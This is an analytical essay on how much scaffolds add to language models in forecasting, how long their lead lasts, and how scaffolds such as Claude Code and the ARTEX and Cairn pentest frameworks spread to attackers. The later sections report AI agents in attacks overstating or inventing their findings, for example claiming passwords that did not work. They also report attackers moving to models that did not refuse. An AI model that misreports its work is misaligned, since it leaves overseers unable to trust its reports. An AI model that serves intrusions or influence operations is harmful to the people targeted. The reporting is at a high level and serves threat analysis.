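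ForecastBench comes close to supplying both halves of the comparison. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, models on its baseline leaderboard get either a bare question or a prompt that gives them room to reason. Its tournament leaderboard allows tools, extra information, further training and ensembles. Subtracting a baseline score from a tournament score gives s only when both entries use the same base model. But Cassi combines several models, and Torchcast, which had the top three entries on a preliminary leaderboard in July 2026, told the Forecasting Research Institute that it mixes commercial models with ones it trained itself.

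Percentages are an awkward scale for this equation. Epoch AI's index assumes that a model with capability C, on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α, will score

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Each time α(C − D) rises by 1, starting from 0, the score goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. A scaffold that adds 1 would therefore raise a middling model's score by 23 points, from 50%, and a strong model's by 3, from 95%. So a gain can shrink in percentage points without shrinking in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the index's intervals also depend on modelling assumptions, like those of IQ. This matters less for the order in which abilities arrive, which depends only on which one first becomes good enough to use.

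### How closely forecasting follows general capability

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between ForecastBench results and Epoch AI's index across 23 models. The original ForecastBench paper, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), found an equally strong correlation between an older set of models' ForecastBench results and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies.

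General capability accounts for a little under half of the variation in how plain models rank as forecasters (0.68 squared is 0.46). With only 23 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.85. The 0.68 estimate is lower than Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.90 between its index and the benchmarks, but that median is inflated because the index uses those benchmarks as inputs.

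Lee and colleagues also tested forecasting where no model could know or look up the answer. They gave 31 models written reports on games of Freeciv at turn 60 and asked what would happen later. The correlation between forecasting performance and Epoch AI's index was 0.48 over all distances. It was 0.63 for questions 30 turns ahead, 0.29 at 150 turns and 0.56 at 210. This uneven pattern may be because all the questions came from 11 games.

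Among models released close together, the relationship is even weaker. On the Metaculus leaderboard, where every model gets the same short prompt and a news search, OpenAI's o3 scored 13.6 and its successor GPT-5 scored 13.7. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort scored 13.4, below GPT-5.1's 16.1 at the same setting. Someone choosing a model for forecasting would do better to test the candidates than to pick the one with the highest general score.

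### Does the gain depend on the model?

In the equation, s is fixed. But if a scaffold works only with a strong model, s depends on g, and a builder can't use the scaffold to get far ahead of general progress.

Metaculus's own simple bots have fallen in the rankings, which seems to support this worry. The best of them finished 2nd in the second quarter of 2025. In autumn 2025, when 34 of the 39 builders who answered the survey used a frontier model (one of the strongest available), the best simple bot came 14th of 134, although a version with agentic search came 10th. In spring 2026 the best came 18th of 173. Metaculus sees a clear shift since autumn 2025 in how well models use forecasting scaffolds, and writes elsewhere that good scaffolding helps "only on top of the right model".

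The rankings fit equally well with the explanation that competitors have moved to similar models. Suppose the models that competitors choose spread their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and their scaffolds spread them by 3. Scaffolds then account for 9/109 of the variance, or 8%. If everybody moves to similar models and the first spread drops to 2 points, scaffolds account for 9/13, or 69%, although no scaffold has improved. Scaffolds would therefore begin to separate competitors once nearly all of them used frontier models, even if s did not depend on g.

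The field also grew, and in spring some of the simple bot's rivals had a newer model. The simple bot ranked about a tenth of the way down the field in both of the last two seasons, so it declined no further between them. According to Metaculus, the five best scaffolded bots running GPT-5 in autumn 2025 beat a simple bot on the same model, which is evidence that s was above zero for GPT-5. But picking the best five after seeing the results favours lucky bots, and nobody ran the same scaffolds on a weaker model.

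Experiments that put one scaffold on several models disagree about whether weaker models gain more from it. The panel of simulated doctors helped weaker models most in Microsoft's test but hurt the weakest most in Tan and colleagues' test. In Wang and colleagues' test, the gain from web search had little to do with a model's skill. A scaffold that supplies missing facts can probably help a weak model a great deal, while one that gives complicated instructions needs a model able to follow them. Each scaffold therefore has to be tested on more than one model to find out which models it helps.

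### General parts and domain parts

Some parts of a scaffold help with almost any task, and others only in one domain. Among the systems described so far, a rough sorting looks like this:

| Part of the system | Where it helps |
|---|---|
| Tools, agentic search, memory, planning | Nearly everywhere |
| More reasoning, several attempts | Most tasks with a checkable or comparable answer |
| Correction of hedged probabilities | Forecasting, and other work that produces probabilities |
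| Archive of resolved questions, market prices | Forecasting |
| Map linking diseases to symptoms and tests | Medical diagnosis |
| Model trained on people's votes about group statements | Drafting statements that a group can accept |

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose general capability, g, starts at 0 and rises by one point a month. A plain model scores 40 + g at mediation and 45 + g at hacking, and each ability begins to matter in the world at a score of 60.

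| What builders add | Mediation reaches 60 | Hacking reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 20 | Month 15 |
| General scaffold, 8 points in both | Month 12 | Month 7 |
| Part that helps only mediation, 8 points | Month 12 | Month 15 |
| Both | Month 4 | Month 7 |

The general scaffold brings both mediation and hacking forward by eight months, so hacking still arrives five months before mediation. The part that helps only mediation makes mediation arrive three months before hacking. Someone who cares about the order should therefore spend money on the second kind, even if the first improves scores on a mediation benchmark just as much.

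If models cannot use the mediation part until g reaches 14, mediation arrives in month 14, one month before hacking instead of three. If the part needs a g of 16, hacking arrives first.

A general scaffold can also change the order when one domain improves more slowly with general capability than the other. If mediation scores 50 + 0.5g, it still reaches 60 in month 20. Adding eight points in both domains then brings mediation forward by 16 months, to month 4, but hacking by only eight months, to month 7. The time gained is s divided by b, so the same number of points saves more months in the domain that improves more slowly. That could be hacking instead, and Epoch AI's field indexes are not enough to tell which domain is slower.

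There is little evidence on whether general or domain-specific parts of a system improve forecasting more. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models at their ordinary and higher reasoning settings, and all eight forecast better at the higher one. GPT-5.1's average score among Metaculus's own bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3. Extra reasoning is a very general improvement, and so is making more model calls. In the autumn 2025 survey, prize winners made about 28 calls per question and other respondents made about 7.

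Some domain-specific habits were also associated with success that autumn. Of the winners, 34% looked up similar questions that had already resolved, while none of the others did, though among the winners this habit was not clearly associated with higher scores. Explicitly calculating how often similar events happen had a correlation of 0.38 with winners' scores, but only 0.02 in the Metaculus survey the following spring, which combined winners and non-winners. Because the builders chose their own methods, we can't separate the value of a habit from the skill of the people who adopt it using either survey.

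A single system can also contain both kinds. In GraphDx, the map of diseases is useful only in medicine, but the code that ranks possible tests could work with any map that links possible causes to observable signs, such as a map of weak points in a computer network.

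## How long a system stays ahead of newer models

A system's lead time is the number of months until a newer model, used without the scaffold, does the task as well as the system. If plain models improve at a steady pace, a division gives the answer:

lead time = system gain / monthly improvement of plain models

If a scaffold adds 6 points and plain models gain 2 points a month, the lead lasts three months. In a domain where plain models gain half a point a month, the same scaffold would stay ahead for a year. The scaffold's gain and the models' monthly gain have to be measured on the same kind of question and the same scale. Forecasting has enough repeated tests to estimate both, but mediation and treaty monitoring do not.

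### The nine-month estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, where the five best scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat a simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so at that rate they would take about 6 to 12 months to close that gap. Metaculus puts the lead at about nine months, which corresponds to a gain of 8 points.

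Metaculus gives the simple bot a news search and combines five of its forecasts, so the nine months are the lead of a good scaffold over a rudimentary one. The lead over a single model call with no news would be longer.

Choosing the five best bots after the results came in has the opposite effect, because it favors lucky bots. In spring 2026 the 95% confidence intervals of the top ten bots were about 8.5 points wide on average, so a bot's average score had a typical error of about 2.2 points. If thirty equally good bots had entered with errors of that size, the five luckiest would have finished about 3 points above their true level. Subtracting 3 points from the measured gains leaves 2 to 8 points, or a lead of roughly two to nine months. That correction is probably too large, because all the bots answered the same questions and so shared some of their luck. Even with a smaller correction,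 the middle of the range is likely to be below nine months.

The pace of progress is just as uncertain. An 8-point lead lasts 13 months if plain models improve by 0.6 points a month and six months if they improve by 1.3. Progress is also uneven. On Metaculus's leaderboard, GPT-5 scored almost the same as o3, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier, and GPT-5.1 then scored more than 2 points higher. A builder may keep the whole lead for months and then lose a large part of it on the day a new model is released.

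ForecastBench allows a rough check. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated in October 2025 that the best models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Dividing AIA Forecaster's two gains over o3 by two different rates of progress gives quite different leads:

| AIA Forecaster's gain over o3 | Lead at 0.016 a year | Lead at 0.036 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0145 (ForecastBench questions) | 11 months | 5 months |
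| 0.0066 (market questions) | 5 months | 2 months |

The faster rate is the Institute's estimate for plain models on market questions when the prompt omits the market price. It probably suits the second row better, because the slower rate comes from models that could copy the price. All four figures are approximate because the questions differ, but they fall in or below Metaculus's range, and none suggests a lead of several years.

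Estimates of progress can also accidentally include gains from scaffolding. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds equated a gap of 0.017 with about a year of progress. They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.117, with a preview of Grok 4.20, which scored 0.102 a year later. But xAI had given Grok web search and a programming tool and averaged eight of its forecasts, while the Institute gave the models it ran itself only basic prompts and no news. Some of that year's improvement therefore came from the system rather than the model, so dividing a system's lead by it would make the lead look too short.

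### The six-month estimate

Scott Alexander gave a shorter estimate in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that models such as ChatGPT and Claude are "only about six months behind" the specialised forecasting systems and would therefore match top human forecasters by the end of the year. He states this in his opening paragraphs without explaining how he reached it.

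Astral Codex Ten's July post gives a different six-month figure, for the time until the best systems catch up with professional forecasters. It extended Metaculus's trend line for plain models to July 2026 and added nine months of progress to account for the lead from scaffolding. This put the best systems at about 31 points, compared with 36 for the professionals. At 0.9 points a month, the systems would need almost six months to close that gap.

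The two posts are hard to reconcile. On the July numbers, plain models scored about 23 points, 13 below the professionals, and would not catch up until autumn 2027. Metaculus's own extrapolation gives June 2027. Plain models could match top forecasters by the end of 2026 only if they improved much faster than the trend, or if the human standard were lower than that of Metaculus's professionals.

Alexander may be right that the lead has shortened, since an increase from 0.9 to 1.3 points a month would be enough. But the people in the field he spoke to in July, some of whom sell scaffolds, thought nine months was too low, and he pointed out that the figure was about nine months old. Six months is best treated as an informed guess, well within the uncertainty of the Metaculus estimate.

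### What the plain bot's rank says

In Metaculus tournaments, the best plain bot fell from 2nd of 96 in spring 2025 to 14th that autumn and 18th in spring 2026. This looks like a direct measure of the lead that scaffolded systems hold, because plain bots should have risen in the rankings if they were catching up.

The bot's 2nd place is misleading, though, because it ran on o3, which was expensive and which few competitors used. Metaculus offered credits to pay for models, but few entrants asked for o3. The winning bot searched in six or seven steps and combined five forecasts, only one of them from o3. A newer model with hardly any scaffold had already overtaken nearly all the older models with better ones, so most scaffolds that season evidently added less than the difference between o3 and the cheaper models they used.

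By spring 2026, the entrants had newer models than Metaculus's own bots, reversing the earlier pattern. Metaculus does not update its bots during a season, and nine of the ten best entrants who answered its survey used a newer model than its best bot did. The plain bot now had an older model as well as a simpler scaffold. Its fall is consistent with a growing gain from the systems built around the models, but its older model could also explain it.

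Ranks also cannot be converted into months of lead over plain models, because they depend on who else is competing. Metaculus warns that newcomers start in the middle of the table with zero points, while entrants who do badly often drop out.

Metaculus's rankings show how a bot fared against its competitors while its model stayed the same. Its GPT-4o bot came 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96 in the next three quarters. Metaculus changed the bot's news source and its prompt slightly during that time, but kept GPT-4o as the model. An unchanged model can also become less accurate as its training data ages. On Daily Oracle, a benchmark Metaculus cites, models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years, and search recovered only part of the loss.

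### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring a system's lead in compute before there were enough forecasting tournaments to calculate it in months. If a model trained with compute C and given an enhancement, such as a scaffold, does as well on a benchmark as a plain model trained with compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improves performance on that benchmark as much as training with five times the compute.

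One of their examples uses school mathematics problems. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, chose one. Together they did better than a 175-billion-parameter version that answered directly. OpenAI had trained both versions of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to size, and the larger version had used about 26 times as much. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore more than 26. Training the second model took only about 0.05% of the original compute, though the pair needed far more compute to run.

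The length of the lead depends on how fast developers increase training compute. If they quadruple it every year, a gain of 5 gives a lead of about 14 months and a gain of 26 about 28 months. These leads would be shorter in practice because newer models also improve through better methods.

The measure has serious weaknesses, most of which Davidson and colleagues set out themselves:

- It can be large because extra compute does little for the task. Fitting a trend line to one mathematics benchmark gave a gain of 1,200,000 for further training on scientific text combined with majority voting, a figure they considered implausible.
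- It has no meaning when a plain model cannot do the task at all. A model that cannot run code will not complete a task that requires running code, however much compute went into training it. This rules out many agent scaffolds.
- It depends on the benchmark. Toolformer, a small model trained to call tools, matched models trained with over 20 times the compute on factual questions, but gained almost nothing on translation.
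- Some of the larger models used for comparison were badly trained for their size. This exaggerated the benefit of step-by-step prompting, and data from newer models gave a smaller gain.

The estimates of compute-equivalent gain rely on figures from other papers, whose writers had reason to choose benchmarks on which their technique did well. The measure is a reasonable way to show that cheap engineering can improve a model as much as a large amount of extra training. For planning, a lead measured directly in months is more useful.

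### Two short leads

Systems have recently held much shorter leads on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks than in forecasting. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. On 3 February 2026, a system by Johan Land that was built on GPT-5.2 and combined many attempts scored 72.9%. OpenAI had reported about 53% for GPT-5.2 alone when it released the model in December, so the system added about 20 points.

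On 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about 69% without Land's system. By 12 February Google had reached 84.6% with Gemini 3 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and so arguably contains an ensemble. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an ordinary model, scored 77.1% a week later. Land's system therefore stayed ahead for nine days if Deep Think counts as a plain model, or sixteen if it doesn't.

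The formula gives a longer lead. The plain score rose 24 points in the ten weeks between GPT-5.2 in December and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, or about 10 points a month, so a 20-point gain should last about two months. It did, counting from the release of GPT-5.2. But Land's score came almost eight weeks after that release, when most of the two months had already passed.

The time it takes to build a system therefore shortens its lead. Some of the ten best bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament took less than 40 hours to build, and others took more than four months of full-time work. If the lead were nine months, a 40-hour build would leave almost all of it, and a four-month build would leave about five months.

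The second case is Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. The best model solved about 5% of its problems when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. Google's co-mathematician system reached 48% in May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. So the system's lead lasted at most about four months, and less if an earlier plain model had already passed 48%. Measuring how much Google's system added would require testing its underlying model alone on the same problems.

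Astra's score comes from a corrected version of the test, which Epoch AI published in June after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A faulty answer key can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, so Google's system might have scored higher on the new set. In the extreme case where 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the system got no credit for any of them, it would have solved 48 of every 58 sound problems. That is 83%, still well below Astra's score.

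These leads were short mainly because plain models were improving extremely fast on both benchmarks, which developers compete on and report scores for at launch. Models have so far improved more slowly at forecasting.

### Absorption and the bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known reason to expect such leads to end. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that can use more and more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own understanding of a problem. In speech recognition, for instance, programs built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation. Sutton argued that building in human knowledge usually helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later stops helping and may even hold back progress.

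Hand-designed scaffolds seem likely to meet the same fate, but Sutton's argument applies more strongly to scaffolds that set out how a model should think than to those that let it make more attempts. He favoured two general methods, learning and search. By search he meant trying out many possibilities, which includes making many attempts and choosing among them.

Several parts of forecasting scaffolds show absorption, meaning that newer models do unaided what the scaffold used to supply. Step-by-step reasoning was once a prompting technique, and developers now train models to do it. Cassi, whose system later led ForecastBench, told Bastani and colleagues that it does not correct its forecasts afterwards because current models are already broadly well calibrated. In 2025, that correction had improved AIA Forecaster's forecasts more than averaging ten runs did.

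The ForecastBench results of January 2026 are perhaps the clearest example. Cassi's many-stage pipeline combined forecasts from o3 and GPT-5 and compared the outcome with the market price. xAI gave Grok the question and its standard tools, and averaged eight forecasts. The two entries tied for second place behind the superforecasters, so a newer model with a very simple scaffold did as well as older models with an elaborate one. Cassi's extra steps may still have helped, since its models were older.

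Some parts of a scaffold are harder for newer models to replace. A model's weights cannot contain news from after its training cutoff, so either the system's builder or the model's maker has to supply search. The Forecasting Research Institute expects capable models to start looking up prediction markets without being told to, which would blur its distinction between plain models and systems. Combining several forecasts has also remained common. Among the prize-winning bots in autumn 2025, 86% did so, as did xAI's minimal entry.

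### Moving the scaffold to the next model

The usual reply to Sutton is that builders can move a scaffold to a newer model. A newer model on its own can overtake a system built on an older one only because it is better in general, even if the scaffold would improve the newer model just as much. In that case, the builder can switch to the newer model and be ahead again.

Suppose a scaffold adds 8 points and a new model arrives every four months that scores 3.6 points higher than the last, which is Metaculus's rate of improvement. On release day, the old system is still 4.4 points ahead of the new plain model. Once the builder moves the scaffold to the new model, the lead is 8 points again, and the system can stay ahead indefinitely. The plain model would take the lead only if a single release brought more than 8 points, and only until the builder moved the scaffold to it.

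If each new model instead absorbs 2 points of the scaffold's gain by learning to do part of what the scaffold did, the gain falls from 8 to 6, 4, 2 and then 0, and the lead ends after four releases, or 16 months. To keep the lead, the builder would have to find 2 points of new improvements per release. Davidson and colleagues thought that some techniques, such as taking the most common answer, might be one-time gains, while tools and agent designs could keep improving. They also expected diminishing returns from combining techniques, but had too little data to measure them.

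Moving a scaffold to a newer model can also go wrong, because instructions written for one model may hold back the next. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, newer models scored much lower with a harness that discarded their earlier reasoning. But Davidson and colleagues noted that larger models often benefit more from these techniques than smaller ones, and Metaculus says that good scaffolding helps only with the right model. If so, the gain from a scaffold could grow with each move to a newer model.

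Cassi is an example of a lead that lasted. Between January and July 2026 it kept a similar architecture, improved how it gathers and organises information, and went from a tie for second place among all forecasters to the best AI entry on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute does not say whether Cassi also changed its models, so the improvement may have come from new models or from better handling of information.

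Metaculus's tournaments span several generations of models. For its spring 2025 match against the professionals, Metaculus selected the ten best bots, three of its own plain bots and seven from other builders. Three of those seven, manticAI, pgodzinai and CumulativeBot, made the team again in spring 2026, although the field had almost doubled, while none of Metaculus's plain bots did. The three builders could have changed their models and rewritten their scaffolds in the meantime, so the result is better evidence that skill at building these systems lasts than that any particular scaffold stays ahead.

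## How the same techniques reach harmful uses

On 26 July 2026 a GitHub user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a scaffold that directs language models through a penetration test, an attempt to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that attackers were running it without permission within weeks. A good scaffold may stay ahead of plain models for months, so attackers who adopt one that quickly can get most of its advantage too.

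### Three routes and their delays

If a system's code is public, an attacker only has to hear about it, download it and learn to run it. If only the idea is public, in a paper or a company's report, someone has to rebuild the system first, which takes longer, though models that write code shorten the job. A vendor's general-purpose scaffold, such as Claude Code, can be used for any purpose from the day it is released, so the only delay is the time until someone tries it on a harmful task.

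| Scaffold | First public release | Harmful use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | February 2025 (preview) | Extortion, reported in August 2025; espionage, detected in mid-September | At most six or seven months |
| HexStrike AI, for security testing | Late summer 2025 | Criminals discussed it at once; a documented attack by May 2026 | Hours for the talk, under a year for the attack |
| CyberStrikeAI, for security testing | 8 November 2025 | An attacker active from 11 January 2026 had it on a server | Two to three months |
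| ARTEX, for security testing | 26 July 2026 | August 2026 | At most five weeks |

The HexStrike row shows why discussion of a tool and its use need separate dates. The security company Check Point, in an article reposted by WWT, found criminals discussing HexStrike within hours. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some claimed to have exploited newly announced flaws with it, but those claims came from forum posts by people with something to sell. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) provides firmer evidence of use. It describes a group with suspected links to China using HexStrike and another open-source agent, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

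The delays are upper limits, since attackers may have started before anyone noticed. But the table includes only scaffolds that attackers adopted, and there must be many they never used. Security testing is also the easiest case for transfer, because a break-in needs the same functions whether or not the owner has agreed to it. ARTEX's delay of a few weeks is probably close to the minimum for published code. Someone who wanted to misuse a mediation scaffold would first have to find a harmful task that it does well.

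The delay between publication and harmful use is hardest to measure for copied ideas. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal or small group that broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A language model wrote the attack plans, which cited academic research on offensive AI agents. This is direct evidence that published research reaches attackers, but AWS does not name the papers, so the delay is unknown.

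The same attacker also reused code. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found CyberStrikeAI on a server that AWS had linked to the campaign, and found 21 internet addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February. Team Cymru suspects that the developer has ties to the Chinese government, so the original release may not have been entirely benign.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked on a stage of an attack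 for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

The group built little that was new. It used a vendor's scaffold and ordinary open-source security tools, and wrote code mainly to connect them. Claude divided the work among sub-agents and kept records between sessions, as agents that do research or write software do. Like them, it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

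Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared the group with others among 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100 although it used only 30 recognised attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to its scaffold. That may be right, but it is one case, and because the score counts actual or potential damage, a group that broke into government agencies would have scored high whatever tools it used.

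Their other figures make the vendor's scaffold look less decisive. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, and these accounts were no more dangerous on average than those that used the chat window or the API. Nearly all the attackers had access to a good general scaffold, so access could not distinguish the worst of them from the rest.

By September 2026 Anthropic thought the espionage group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the spread took at most ten months from the public report on the espionage group. It is unclear how much of the spread was copying, because legitimate developers had already settled on lead agents with sub-agents, and anyone could download PentAGI, a security-testing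 scaffold that works in much the same way.

### Security-testing agents in criminal hands

On 7 October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that an attacker had used ARTEX to breach a South Korean finance company. ARTEX's author denied any involvement and withdrew the code the next day. By then other users had copied it more than 12,000 times on GitHub. Translated and renamed versions are still in circulation, and there is a commercial edition.

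The FBI warned on 13 November about growing abuse of ARTEX, an AI-driven pentesting framework. Some attackers went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. In an attack through the backup service ConnectWise, the attackers seem to have tried to access more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives that figure for attempts and at least 162 for confirmed compromises, about 7%. Infosecurity Magazine instead writes that the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 systems.

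Other campaigns also attacked many targets and breached fewer. A Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days and got into at least nine. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX, and the theft of about 8.2 million records.

Cairn, another open-source program, is harder to assign to a route. Its developer describes it as a general-purpose problem-solving engine, but attackers have used it to break into computers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced 25 Cairn operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. The attackers gained access or took data at ten of them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). They ran Cairn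 on three Chinese models and seem to have switched from a cheaper DeepSeek model to a stronger one for targets that had resisted earlier attempts, which suggests that a better model was still worth paying for even with the scaffold in place.

Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity. One person, or a few, had attacked 19 organisations within two weeks, mostly through familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords and old bugs. Amazon described a partial exception in a separate campaign, covered in Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026). Agents running on Cairn failed against university servers in East Asia for nearly a day, then found a previously unreported flaw in a medical-imaging program and exploited it in about 11 minutes.

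### Language models and voter data

The clearest example of an influence operation combining a language model with data about its audience targeted Malaysia. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a commercial platform, which Anthropic linked to an Istanbul technology company, that held census data, electoral data and millions of voter records. Its operators used Claude to build a system for profiling voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. They also ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site, whose domain they registered on 10 May 2026. They used Claude Code to help build the control panels.

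There is no evidence that the operation worked. Anthropic placed it in the second category of a scale that measures how far such campaigns spread, meaning that its material appeared on several platforms but did not reach real communities. The operators' statistics counted likes and views that their own fake accounts had produced. Google had similarly judged in May that the operators of the influence campaigns it follows were building better tools, but that AI had not given them any breakthrough ability.

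### What the engineering adds

Threat reports can show that attackers use scaffolds, but not how much the scaffolds help. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) measured this on InterCode CTF, a set of security puzzles solved by finding hidden text. The researchers gave a hypothetical attacker a small computing budget to divide between improving an agent beforehand and running it for longer. Less than $36 of computing raised the agent's performance by more than 40% in relative terms, enough to take an agent from solving 50 puzzles out of 100 to solving more than 70.

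The gain was largest when the environment reset after each attempt, so mistakes had no lasting effect. On a real network, a failed attempt may lock an account or set off an alarm. The researchers also found that even basic prompt refinement could beat running the same agent many times, so a safety evaluation that only repeats attempts will underestimate what an attacker could do on a small budget.

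In ARC Evals' 2024 experiments, engineering added 8 points to a success rate of 30%. That is a relative gain of about 27%, not so far from 40%, though 8 points looks much less alarming. The gain was also within the noise, and only two of the 195 tasks concerned hacking. OpenAI's own further training had raised the GPT-4 agent's success rate far more, from 5% to 30%.

Persuasion experiments showed the same order of importance. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the conversation to the individual mattered less. If an ordinary conversation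 moved opinions by 10 points, the best prompting would raise that to 12.7 and the best post-training to 15.1.

A prompt is the easiest part of a system to copy, so the 27% effect from prompting is the more worrying figure for transfer to harmful uses. It is also larger than the effect in forecasting, where none of the prompt wordings that Schoenegger and colleagues tested reliably helped. Post-training is harder to copy, but the method is familiar. Google DeepMind trained the Habermas Machine on people's ratings of group statements, and a propagandist could train a model on ratings of how persuasive messages are.

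Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. These methods worked by getting models to find and use information quickly. An honest mediator would have to give up some of the added persuasiveness to stay accurate, while a propagandist would not.

Personal tailoring had only a small effect in the experiments, which is mildly reassuring about the Malaysian platform because voter data may be less useful than its sellers suggested. However, the experiments did not test the choice of whom to contact, which is the main use of constituency data. People who agree to talk politics with a chatbot for a study may also be easier to persuade than people scrolling past a fake account.

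### Forecasts for traders and for attackers

A better forecast is useful to anyone whose plans depend on the future. The most visible private use so far is in markets. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to The Straits Times. That is nearly 16 doublings. But this is one trader's result, and people who lost their money go unreported, so it is weak evidence of the typical advantage. On busy markets, AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the market price.

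Apart from fees, one trader's profit on a prediction market is another's loss. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other founder, expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon and leave little for ordinary users. Toby Shevlane of Mantic thinks AI forecasts are probably already having a small effect on financial markets, because some of his customers use them for trading. These harms are modest, but trading creates a demand for better forecasting that does not depend on governments or peacemakers.

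The more serious possibility is that hostile actors use these techniques for planning. A government deciding when to attack its neighbour needs the same conditional forecasts as one deciding whether to sign a treaty, because both want to know how others will respond. There is little public evidence of this use. The attack plans that AWS found gave expected success rates and time estimates for each step, which are forecasts of a sort. These forecasts do not seem to have been good, since the attacker's own notes record repeated failures.

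Anthropic also found Chinese-speaking operators, including two students, running 13 agents that collected public military and government material on a schedule. Another program summarised and scored the documents in the style of intelligence reports. This resembles the retrieval stage of a forecasting system, but it produced no forecasts. Veselovsky told AFP that he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems than his, but he offered no evidence that they do.

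Forecasting can also help the intended victims of an attack anticipate it, unless the attacker misleads their forecaster with planted news.

### What slows transfer and what speeds it

A scaffold does not give an attacker access to a target. The attacker who reached 600 devices got in through weak passwords and management pages open to the internet, and moved on to easier targets when systems were up to date or their ports were closed. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, more than half used a model to write malicious software, but only 54 used one to move between machines inside a network.

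Attackers also get little feedback. A forecasting team can backtest on thousands of questions, but an attacker's practice puzzles are a poor substitute for a defended network. False reports from agents make this worse. Check Point found that ARTEX agents still fail and claim successes they have not had, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. Well-organised groups can get round the lack of feedback by practising on their own copies of a product. The operators with the 13 collection agents did this, and one of their projects found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

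Vendors can monitor the use of their own models. Anthropic closed the espionage group's accounts over about ten days, and in its September 2026 report only one case involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. That case concerned distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers. But attackers can switch to other models. The FBI found that most of the ARTEX servers it analysed ran Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, because these are capable enough, cheap, and did not visibly refuse. Other attackers steal access, and Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports cases in which criminals ran up more than $100,000 a day in AI charges on a victim's account.

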